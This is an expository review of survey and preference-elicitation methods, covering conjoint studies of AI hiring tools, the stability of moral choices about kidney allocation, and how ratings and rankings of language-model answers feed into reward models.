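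However, the result doesn't prove that applicants value appeals for their own sake. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may doubt whether appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes. Applicants may also have assumed that the stated error rate already included corrections made on appeal, since they weren't told whether it did. Interactions that run in opposite directions for different people could also cancel out in the average, and eight choices per person are too few to check this.

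Human involvement was the exception, adding 28.5 percentage points to a system's chance of being chosen at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% is statistically significant in percentage points but not in a logit model, which measures effects on the odds of being chosen. People seldom chose systems that both decided alone and made many mistakes, so these systems' share of choices could not fall much further. The apparent interaction may therefore come from the choice of scale, like the interactions in ratings that disappear after taking logarithms.

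Respondents also rated how acceptable each system was, and these ratings put the attributes in much the same order as the choices did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But respondents rated each pair on the same screen where they made their choice, and may have wanted the two answers to match. Agreement was much weaker for individuals. The correlation between how strongly a person's choices favoured human involvement and their general views on AI hiring was between −0.14 and 0.14. Each person made only eight choices, so noise alone could keep this correlation low.

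### Dominated options and ignored attributes

A dominance check looks for people who choose an option that is no better on any attribute and worse on at least one. Researchers can deliberately add tasks containing such an option, but random profiles also produce them by chance. If every applicant prefers fewer errors, a human decision to an AI deciding alone, and systems that have each of the four other features, about 22% of the tasks in the hiring study should contain a dominated system, or about 3,400 of the 15,352 choices. Wang and colleagues don't report how often applicants chose the dominated system, although this could be calculated from their data.

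As with the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues checked, a person may fail a dominance test only because she disagrees with the researcher about which option is better, for instance because she distrusts human recruiters. Passing also doesn't show that someone considered every attribute, because an applicant who looks only at error rates will never choose a dominated system unless the two error rates are equal.

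Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, warns that presenting profiles as tables can lead respondents to focus on one or two prominent attributes and ignore the others. This behaviour, called attribute non-attendance, makes small effects hard to interpret. The bias audit's effect of 6.8 points might mean that all applicants cared about it a little, or that half ignored it and the effect was 13.6 points among the other half.

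A researcher could test for this with pairs of systems that differ only in the audit. Anyone who is indifferent to the audit should choose at random. But such pairs also draw attention to the audit, so a person who overlooked it in a full table may start to care about it. Wang and colleagues asked a simpler question about attention after the tasks, and 92% of respondents correctly said that the error rate had varied. This shows that they noticed the error rate, but not that they understood or used it.

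### Asking the same question twice

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) measured how often people contradict themselves within a single survey. They reran eight published political experiments with new respondents. After five tasks, they repeated the first one with the left and right profiles swapped, so that anyone who always clicked on the left would choose a different profile the second time. Respondents chose the same profile both times in 73% to 81% of cases, depending on the experiment. None of the 9,472 people in the researchers' surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

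To correct for this, Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent has a real preference between the two profiles but reports the opposite with probability τ. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. If errors are independent, the rate of agreement is

(1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

Solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

With 75% agreement, the error rate τ is (1 − √0.5)/2, or about 0.15. This is lower than the 25% disagreement rate because a mistake in either task is enough to make the two answers disagree.

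These errors make effects look smaller. If a share ρ of people really prefer a profile, the share who choose it is

ρ(1 − τ) + (1 − ρ)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)ρ.

An AMCE is the difference between two such shares, so the added τ cancels and the observed effect equals the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2τ, or 0.71. The observed effect is therefore about 29% too small, and dividing it by 0.71 corrects it.

Wang and colleagues didn't repeat any tasks. If their respondents were also 75% consistent, the effect of an appeal would rise from 15.6 to about 22 points, and every other effect would grow by the same proportion. The order of the attributes would stay the same. The main conclusion about error rates would also hold, because the corrected confidence intervals for the appeal, opt-out, explanation and bias audit would all remain within 5 points of zero.

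Researchers can also estimate consistency without repeating a task. Clayton and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that shared some attributes and found that people's choices agreed more often when fewer attributes differed. In all eight experiments, extending this trend to pairs with no differences gave estimates close to those from repeated tasks. The hiring data would allow the same calculation.

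The correction requires that errors be unrelated to people's preferences, but people might make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good. Clayton and colleagues tested 48 pairs of news articles in two samples and found no clear pattern in which pairs produced more errors. A choice with a dominated option, such as a plainly worse hiring system, would be a harder test. If the error rate were constant, about 15% of people would choose the worse system, which seems too high.

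Error rates differed between groups, and were often higher among younger, non-white and male respondents. This can make groups appear to have different preferences when they don't. Suppose an appeal has a true effect of 20 points for both young and old applicants, but the young make errors 20% of the time and the old 10%. The observed effects will be 12 and 16 points, respectively. Clayton and colleagues therefore recommend correcting each group separately. In their reanalyses, the correction increased about 82% of the differences between groups, reduced 12% and reversed 5%.

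Like any retest, a repeated task misses misunderstandings that stay the same both times, and the correction then treats them as real preferences. A longer gap between the questions is needed to detect preferences that change from day to day.

### Language models as respondents

Some researchers hope to replace survey respondents with language models, which are cheaper and don't get tired. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this on six of the eight experiments that Clayton and colleagues had repeated. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each real respondent's demographic details and the same profiles to choose between.

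All the models passed a test of whether each attribute level appeared about as often in their chosen profiles as in people's. But this test was very easy. One of its measures is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones, and the pass mark was 0.3. In the hiring study, choosing systems by coin toss would give a distance from the real applicants' choices of only about 0.06 on appeals and 0.10 on who decides.

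No model predicted individual choices well enough to pass the test, which required a score of 0.7 on a measure close to the proportion of correct predictions. Human inconsistency doesn't explain this failure, because with an error rate of 15%, a model that correctly represented everyone's real preferences would still match about 85% of their recorded choices.

The models often predicted the direction of an effect correctly but got its size wrong. Their typical error was often more than 5 points, the size of the median effect in a review of 15 prominent choice experiments. They were even less accurate on differences between groups of respondents. Because the original results were public, the models may have been trained on them, and would probably do worse on a new question. Newer models might do better, though, since Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced ones because of their cost.

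Switching models often changed the estimates by more than their sampling error, while changing the randomness of a model's answers made little difference. Generating thousands more answers from one model would therefore make an estimate look more precise without showing how much it depends on the choice of model.

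## Repeated choices between kidney patients

Repeating a choice task within one survey doesn't show whether people would make the same choice a few days later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions repeatedly over two weeks about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They were testing a common way of teaching AI tools people's moral preferences, in which each person takes a survey once and a model learns from the answers.

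### Two weeks of the same six pairs

Participants made 60 choices per session, each between two fictional patients, for up to ten sessions. Patients in Study One had four attributes: decades of life gained from the transplant, child dependents, past serious crimes, and alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. Patients in Study Two had five: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

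Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients left and right and shuffled the attributes to make the repeats hard to recognise. They expected almost everyone to agree on three of these pairs and opinions to differ on the other three. The table shows one pair of each kind from Study Two.

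| | Easy pair, A | Easy pair, B | Controversial pair, A | Controversial pair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |
| Share of choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

The studies recruited 30 and 82 people, but the analysis covers only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. People who answer that many questions may be more careful than average.

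A person's stability on a pair is

stability = times she chose the patient she chose more often / times she saw the pair.

If she chose patient A eight times out of ten, her stability is 80%. It can't fall below 50%, because the patient she chose more often got at least half of her choices. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would usually score above 50%, averaging about 62% over ten repeats and 59% over twenty, because the tosses seldom split exactly evenly.

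The measure ignores the order of the answers, so a person who chose A in the first five sessions and B in the last five has the same stability, 50%, as a person who alternated between them. The measure also makes answers look steadier than a simple retest would. If someone chose A eight times out of ten, two of her answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time.

### Which answers changed

Stability on the easy pairs averaged about 99% in both studies. On the three controversial pairs in Study Two, it averaged 86%, 86% and 88%. In Study One, only one of the three pairs that the researchers expected to be controversial divided people, and its stability was 90%. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the instability on controversial pairs as about 10% to 18%, but the averages for these four pairs range from 10% to 14%. On each controversial pair in Study Two, at least 15 people never changed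 their answer, while a few had a stability at or near 50%. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

The easy pairs also serve as a dominance check. In five of the six, one patient was at least as good on every attribute (if longer working hours count in a patient's favour), and participants chose the other patient in 1% of cases or fewer. Clayton and colleagues assume a single error rate when they correct choice experiments. These results are evidence against that assumption, because participants in Study Two departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on harder pairs.

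Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, participants took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice, and 9 to 10 seconds when they kept to it. Few of the changes were misclicks, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't fully explain the changes either, since both pairs in the table differ on all five attributes but only one produced unstable answers.

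### Close calls in a weighted sum

Boerstler and colleagues measured how difficult a pair was for a particular person by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to her choices. In this model, a patient's score is a weighted sum of the attributes, so the attributes can't interact. The model also assumes that each extra unit of an attribute counts the same, so a second dependent matters as much as the first, and that only the differences between the patients matter.

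Suppose a participant's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.8 for each dependent and zero for everything else. In the easy pair, patient A would gain 15 more years than patient B and has two more dependents, so A's score is 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1 higher, and the model predicts that the participant will choose A 96% of the time. In the controversial pair, A has one more dependent but would gain ten fewer years. The difference in scores is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the model predicts that the participant will choose A 45% of the time, and her answers will vary when the pair is repeated even though her weights stay the same.

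On the controversial pairs in Study Two, people chose more consistently when their weights put the two patients further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. But the researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs. Someone who keeps switching between two patients will tend to get weights that put those patients close together, so some of the correlation may be circular.

In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights without the repeated pairs. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions and judged patients described by eight attributes. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and pairs that were close under a person's weights were again less stable. But a person who answers erratically tends to get small weights on every attribute, which makes every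 pair look close for her. The link between closeness and instability may therefore reflect differences between people as well as between pairs.

### Thresholds, tie-breakers and points

People may not be using a weighted sum at all. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each interviewee explained their choices on three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from the earlier work, and were reused because people had often changed their answers to them.

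Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute non-linearly. One cared only whether a patient had any dependents, because they thought leaving one child without a parent was terrible enough that a second child shouldn't change the decision. Another put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Two said that dependents mattered only if the dependents, or the patient, were young. Others gave each patient points, sometimes with extra weight for the attributes they cared about most, and used their top attribute to break ties.

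A weighted sum can reproduce some of these rules exactly. One such rule compares patients on dependents first, then breaks ties by alcohol, then crimes, and finally decades of life. If the patients never differ by more than two steps on any attribute, as in Study One, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduce this rule. The three lower attributes together contribute at most 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26 points, so they cannot outweigh a difference of one dependent.

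| Rule | Can a sum reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Having any dependents counts, however many | Yes, if the attribute is "none or some" instead of a number |
| Fixed order of tie-breakers | Yes, with steep enough weights |
| Dependents count only if the patient is young | No, because age and dependents interact |
| Years of life decide unless they are close, and then dependents do | No, because choices can form a cycle |

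The rule about close years can produce a cycle because two small differences in years can add up to one that is no longer close. The same thing can happen with minutes when someone chooses the more careful train-booking assistant unless it is more than three minutes slower. Someone could follow the rule about close years perfectly every day for two weeks, and no model that gives each patient a single score would reproduce all her choices.

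Most interviewees nevertheless said that assigning weights described well how they decided, although they could rank the attributes only roughly and couldn't give exact weights. How people explain their choices aloud may also differ from how they made them. The interviews are better evidence of which rules people find natural than of how often they use them.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, looked for such rules in the choices from Boerstler and colleagues' studies. Their model transforms each attribute, for example by treating one dependent and two dependents alike, and then adds up the results. It also lets one attribute change how the others count. It predicted 90% of new choices in both studies, while a plain weighted sum predicted 90% in Study One and 89% in Study Two. The new model had a clearer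 advantage, 89% to 85%, in predicting the choices of simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to follow rules from the interviews.

The two models can describe the same person very differently. For one participant in Study One, dependents and alcohol mattered most in the weighted sum. In the other model, the first dependent also counted much more than the second, and extra decades of life mattered only if a patient had no dependents. The other model was 78% accurate and the weighted sum 76%, a gap too small to settle which description is right.

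A better test would use pairs on which the models disagree. Suppose both patients have one child, but one would gain 30 years of life and the other 10. Under the first model, the participant should prefer the longer gain if she gives it any positive weight, while under the second she should have no preference. Random pairs rarely distinguish the models this clearly. The version that Cousins and colleagues fitted also gives each patient a single score, so it cannot reproduce a cycle.

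### From one session to another

The same problem affects tests of whether people change their rules over time. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. They used logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and can pick up thresholds and interactions. For comparison, they did the same with an artificial participant that always followed a fixed order of tie-breakers.

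| Average agreement between models | Study One, forest | Study One, weighted sum | Study Two, forest | Study Two, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Artificial participant, different sessions | 88% | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Different people, all sessions | 75% | 80% | 73% | 78% |

Even the artificial participant's models disagreed on about one pair in ten, because 60 answers aren't enough to learn a rule exactly. Real people's models disagreed more, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the artificial participant never made a mistake or wavered on a close call. A real person with a fixed rule and some noise in her answers would also produce session models that disagree more than the artificial participant's. A fairer comparison would add as much noise to the artificial participant's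 answers as the researchers saw on the repeated pairs.

People agreed with themselves only five to seven points more than they agreed with each other, which seems a surprisingly small gap. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with herself were trained on one session each. If the models of different people had also been trained on one session each, they would probably have agreed less, which would have widened the gap.

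In the follow-up, session models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12. Random error at a constant rate wouldn't produce this decline. Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 participants at the median on two measures: the stability of their answers to the repeated pairs and the agreement between their session models. On both measures, 147 participants were in the more stable half and 153 were in the less stable half.

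For the 153 unstable people, the estimated importance of the attributes shifted a great deal over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total shift. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total adds up squared changes between sessions, so it can only go up, and noise in the estimates is enough to raise it. The same group also appeared to use more attributes than the other participants, but erratic answers can make a model assign weight to attributes that the person ignores.

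The stable people changed too. Their choices came to depend more on their most important attribute, although their answers to the repeated pairs hardly changed. They may have been simplifying their rule, or practice may have made their answers less noisy, which would also concentrate the estimated weights. A change of rule would not show up in the six repeated pairs if the old and new rules gave the same answers to all six.

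### Three explanations of a changed answer

Suppose a participant gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday. She may have made a random error, such as misreading a number. She may be nearly indifferent, so that small things tip the choice either way. Or she may have changed her way of deciding, perhaps because she no longer thinks that dependents should count. The three explanations make different predictions:

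| | Random error | Near-indifference | Changed way of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers change | Any, at a similar rate | Those on pairs that are close for her | Those on which her old and new rules disagree |
| Two answers in one session | Differ as often as answers days apart | Differ as often as answers days apart | Usually agree |
| A model of her early answers | Equally inaccurate in all later sessions | Equally inaccurate in all later sessions | Becomes less accurate after the change |

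Answers were 99% stable on easy pairs and 86% stable on controversial ones, so random error at a constant rate can't explain both figures. People could misread close pairs more often because these take more work to compare, but the slower answers and the link with estimated closeness fit near-indifference better. Near-indifference is probably the main reason answers changed on the controversial pairs. In the follow-up, which varied difficulty by design, answers were less stable on pairs with more trade-offs between attributes. These pairs also take more work to compare, so this result doesn't rule out misreading.

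Some evidence also suggests that a minority changed how they decided. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session of an unstable person's answers, its errors on later sessions increased with the number of questions since training. This increase was significant for three of the four sessions they trained on. While explaining themselves in the interviews, four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life.

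Rising errors could also mean that people became bored and careless. Repeats within a session can distinguish carelessness from a new rule. If someone was careless by the fifth session, her two answers to the same pair in that session should often differ. If she had adopted a new rule, the two answers should usually match each other and differ from her answers in the first session. Study Two and the follow-up both showed each repeated pair twice per session, so their data allow this test. The stability scores can't be used for it, because they pool repeats from the same session with repeats from different days.

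### A system trained on one session

A single session may be enough to learn what someone wants in easy cases. For close calls, a system trained on one session can't distinguish a firm preference from a choice the person would have reversed the next day. In the follow-up, the error rate of individual models was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. High average accuracy can therefore hide poor predictions for a large group of users.

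The study needs difficult pairs because only close choices show how many years of life a participant would give up for a dependent. If one patient is better in every way, the answer is predictable. Active learning chooses each question by how much the answer should improve the model, so it tends to pick close pairs. In simulations, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that one such method still learned faster than random questioning when answers were noisy only because the two options were close. When the person's weights varied, active learning kept its advantage only if the variation was small. It also did no better than random questioning when the person's real rule was very different from the kind of model being fitted. A developer therefore needs to know why answers change before deciding how to select questions.

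The reason a participant's answers change also affects what the system should do. If the changes are random error, averaging her repeated answers removes it. If she is nearly indifferent, averaging may turn a 55% tendency into a firm rule, and recording the pair as a tie would be more accurate. A tie doesn't decide who gets the kidney, though, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent. If she has changed her rule, averaging would mix the old rule with the new one and perhaps produce a rule she never held.

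Using a participant's latest answers isn't always right either. If she looks only at years of life by the fifth session, she may have worked out what she cares about, or she may be tired of reading eight attributes. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, and suggest also asking people for their reasons. An interviewer could show her a pair on which her first and last sessions disagree and ask which answer she stands by. She might revise that judgement too, but the developer would at least learn whether she regards the change as a mistake.

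The participants in both studies were members of the public, who chose between imaginary patients over two weeks at most. Doctors who make such decisions regularly might be more consistent, and preferences could shift further over months or years.

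## Attribute scores, overall ratings and rankings of language-model answers

The kidney studies repeated a question in the same form. Researchers studying language-model answers have more often collected both scores for individual answers and choices between two answers, to check whether both methods favour the same answer. Developers train systems on both kinds of judgement, so a mismatch between scores and choices affects what those systems learn.

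### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two ways of judging 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw both answers together and chose the better one or called them equal. The study pooled three people's judgements of each answer or pair, converted the ratings into rankings (a 5 beats a 4), and compared these rankings with the direct choices. The table gives percentages of all pairs.

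| | Ranked equal | A ranked higher | B ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| A rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| B rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The verdicts match in 40.6% of pairs and differ in 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the language model GPT-3.5, but its tables have these figures the other way round.)

Most mismatches involved a tie. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs.

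Ties also mean different things in the two formats. People filling in the ranking form were asked to use "equal" sparingly. Ratings can tie without anyone deciding that the answers are equal, since someone might give two answers a 6 and still prefer one. Pooling ratings can create more ties. If the researchers rounded average ratings here, as they did when measuring agreement between annotators, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both became 5.

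Agreement is still weak if we exclude ties. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winner was the same in about two thirds of those, compared with half expected by chance. Across all pairs, the verdicts matched 40.6% of the time, not far above the roughly 33% expected from unrelated verdicts with the same proportions of ties and wins.

Changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. To measure agreement within one format, Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's ranking with the majority verdict of the other three, and found 62.7% agreement. That figure includes half a point for each case where one side said "equal" and the other picked a winner. The figure for agreement between formats, 40.6%, includes no points for such cases, which made up 45.0% of the comparisons. With half points, agreement between formats is 40.6 + 45.0/2 =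 63.1%.

This doesn't rule out an effect of format. Each format's verdict combined three people's answers, so it should be more consistent than a fourth person's answer. Two separate panels of three using the same format should therefore agree more than 62.7% of the time. The researchers could not check this because only four people answered each item, too few for a second panel.

Different people did the rating and the ranking, so the table doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. GPT-3.5 is a better test because the same model did both. Its ratings and rankings disagreed in 58% of 42,000 comparisons, but only 8.9% were reversals. The researchers asked it to rank each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Some of its ties therefore reflect sensitivity to order.

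### Why the formats might disagree

Ratings and rankings sometimes produced different winners partly because the choice between the two answers was close. In these cases, the answers' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner. The people doing the ranking also disagreed with each other more on pairs where the two formats produced different winners.

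Bansal and colleagues think that rating answers individually and comparing them also draw attention to different attributes. In one example, a model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people in 15 to 30 words. One answer was short but had no blank. The other was a rambling story that broke most of the rules. Two of three people preferred the story when they saw both, and one of them called the short answer "kind of boring in comparison". Three other people rated the short answer on its own and gave it 4, 4 and 5. The story got 2, 1 and 2, mostly because it ignored the instructions.

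The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people reward dense answers when rating and accurate ones when ranking. Both patterns may occur, but single examples can't show which is more common.

In a further test, people saw two answers together and rated both from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 comparisons, these ratings disagreed with the separate ratings about which answer was better, although both used the same scale. Seeing the answers side by side may have changed the ratings, but without a repeat of the separate ratings, we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise.

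### The format can change which system looks better

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new requests. Human judges compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When the judges ranked the answers, ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Answers chosen by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those chosen by the rankings-trained one won 45.1%. When the judges rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5.0 points and the rankings-trained one by 4.3. The rankings-trained model's 5.9-point lead had become a 0.7-point deficit, which could easily be chance with 553 requests. The human data therefore show that the lead disappeared,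 but not that it reversed.

The reversal is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In a version of the experiment with smaller reward models, the ratings-trained model won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, but the rankings-trained model won by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 ranked them. However, the training data also came from GPT-3.5, so a reward model trained on its ratings could learn whatever tends to raise them, including quirks that no human shares.

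The two reward models also used different training formulas. To check whether this mattered, the researchers converted the ratings into rankings and trained both models with the same formula. Each model still did better when evaluated in its own format. A developer who evaluates a system only in the format used to train it may therefore overestimate the improvement.

### Which errors lower an overall score

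An overall rating doesn't record what the rater noticed. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten types of error. Most of the texts came from four language models, and the rest were human-written references. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating, using lasso regression, which sets the weakest effects to zero.

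Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the material in the request lowered them much less. Four types of error, including harmful content, had a weight of zero.

Each of the four types appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, and lasso's penalty on weights makes rare errors hard to detect, so the zero doesn't mean that people tolerate harm. If the errors are unrelated and the penalty has its usual form, an error found in 0.5% of texts would need to lower the rating by more than two points to get any weight.

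The low weight for factual errors is also ambiguous. The raters may not have cared much about accuracy, or they may not have noticed the errors. The error checkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the overall raters did not. The factual-error labels were also unreliable, with agreement between checkers of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Noise in the labels shrinks the estimated weight, so we can't conclude that people value accuracy less than getting an answer.

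A person's overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its individual attributes. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some texts that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, apparently because they had already decided the answers were bad. Neither kind of error depends on the request.

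Checking for errors also influenced overall ratings. For almost every type of error, the error checkers' own overall ratings were more closely related to the errors than the separate group's ratings were. Asking about attributes first can therefore create some of the agreement between decomposed and direct judgements that a researcher hopes to measure.

### Confident answers and missed mistakes

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a sample to estimate the true error rate. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

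| Requested style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

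The sample was small. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. But neither problem easily explains a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Factual accuracy can be checked against an outside standard, unlike a preference between two train-booking assistants, and here the crowdworkers were often wrong. Their accuracy scores measured how accurate an answer sounded. Changing the weights cannot correct this, because the error is in the attribute score, and a higher weight on accuracy would increase the reward for sounding confident.

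Overall ratings have the same problem. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings, though better answers may also seem more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

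### From five scores to one reward

Developers who collect attribute scores have to combine them into a single number for a reward model. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) released 37,000 samples scored for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as overall helpfulness. They wanted to stop reward models from learning accidental patterns, such as a preference for long answers that aren't helpful.

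The first dataset had one annotator per answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used at least three, who scored two answers to each of 10,681 requests from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes. A reward model then learns to predict all five scores for a new answer. For part of their training, the researchers combined three of the predictions into what they call a goodness score:

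goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

When they tested the reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is supposed to be better, they also added 0.55 × complexity and subtracted 0.4 × verbosity.

The researchers found these weights by searching for the ones that best separated the better answers in RewardBench from the worse ones, not by asking annotators. The weights therefore reflect that benchmark, and they somewhat inflate the model's score on it.

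The annotation guidelines include a pair of answers that we can score by hand. The request is to say, "Yes or No", whether a quoted paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. One answer is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph."

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
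| Full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With the three-attribute weights, "No" gets 2.6 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.6 and the full sentence gets 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95. The same calculation gives the other totals.

| Weights | "No" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three attributes, from the search | 7.60 | 6.95 |
| Five attributes, from the search | 7.60 | 6.70 |
| Five attributes, all +1 | 12 | 14 |
| Five attributes, all +1 except −1 for verbosity | 12 | 10 |

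Giving every attribute a weight of +1 reverses the result, because the full sentence then earns points for being longer and more complex. Dawes found that equal weights often work well when a higher score is better on every attribute, but a higher verbosity score isn't better here.

A weighted sum also can't represent a preference for medium length. In another part of the study, the researchers trained a language model to produce answers with requested attribute scores. Requesting 2 on both complexity and verbosity gave better answers than requesting 4. If we choose the answer with scores closest to 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, we pick the full sentence, because it is one point off on two attributes, while "No" is two points off on two.

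### A list that already contains the overall rating

The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating". Helpfulness is therefore close to a direct rating of the whole answer, and adding it to correctness and coherence counts some qualities twice. This may be acceptable if the aim is to predict the preferred answers in a benchmark, but the weight of 0.8 on correctness then doesn't measure how much annotators value correctness.

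In the data, helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94. Helpfulness was less correlated with coherence (0.50), complexity (0.18) and verbosity (0.06). Because helpfulness and correctness scores also had almost the same spread, a sum of the two with weights of 0.65 and 0.8 has a correlation of about 0.98 with helpfulness alone. Changing those two weights can therefore hardly affect the ranking of typical answers.

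Annotators may really have judged helpfulness mainly by correctness, but the figure of 0.94 is suspiciously high. Agreement between two annotators was about 0.79 on both attributes, on a measure that behaves much like a correlation. If we treat disagreement as error, the average of three annotators has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92.

If the errors were unrelated, the correlation should then not exceed 0.92 either. This calculation is rough, but a higher correlation suggests that some errors were shared.

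The agreement figures depend on which judgements the researchers kept. Wang, Dong and colleagues collected up to five annotations per answer and kept the three that agreed best. They also dropped about 10% of samples, whose helpfulness scores still differed too much. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and other improvements, and to 0.79 after the last filter. Filtering removes careless ratings but also, as the researchers acknowledge, some cases where careful people want different things.

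### When the same annotators rate and then choose

The annotators for HelpSteer2 also compared the two answers to each request. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report a correlation of 0.90 between these preferences and the differences in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues found weak agreement, but the designs were very different. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored both answers and then immediately chose between them, so they could make their choice fit their scores. Bansal and colleagues used different people for the two tasks, which adds disagreement. A test with the same people and a delay between the tasks would avoid both problems.

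When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that comparisons can reveal differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

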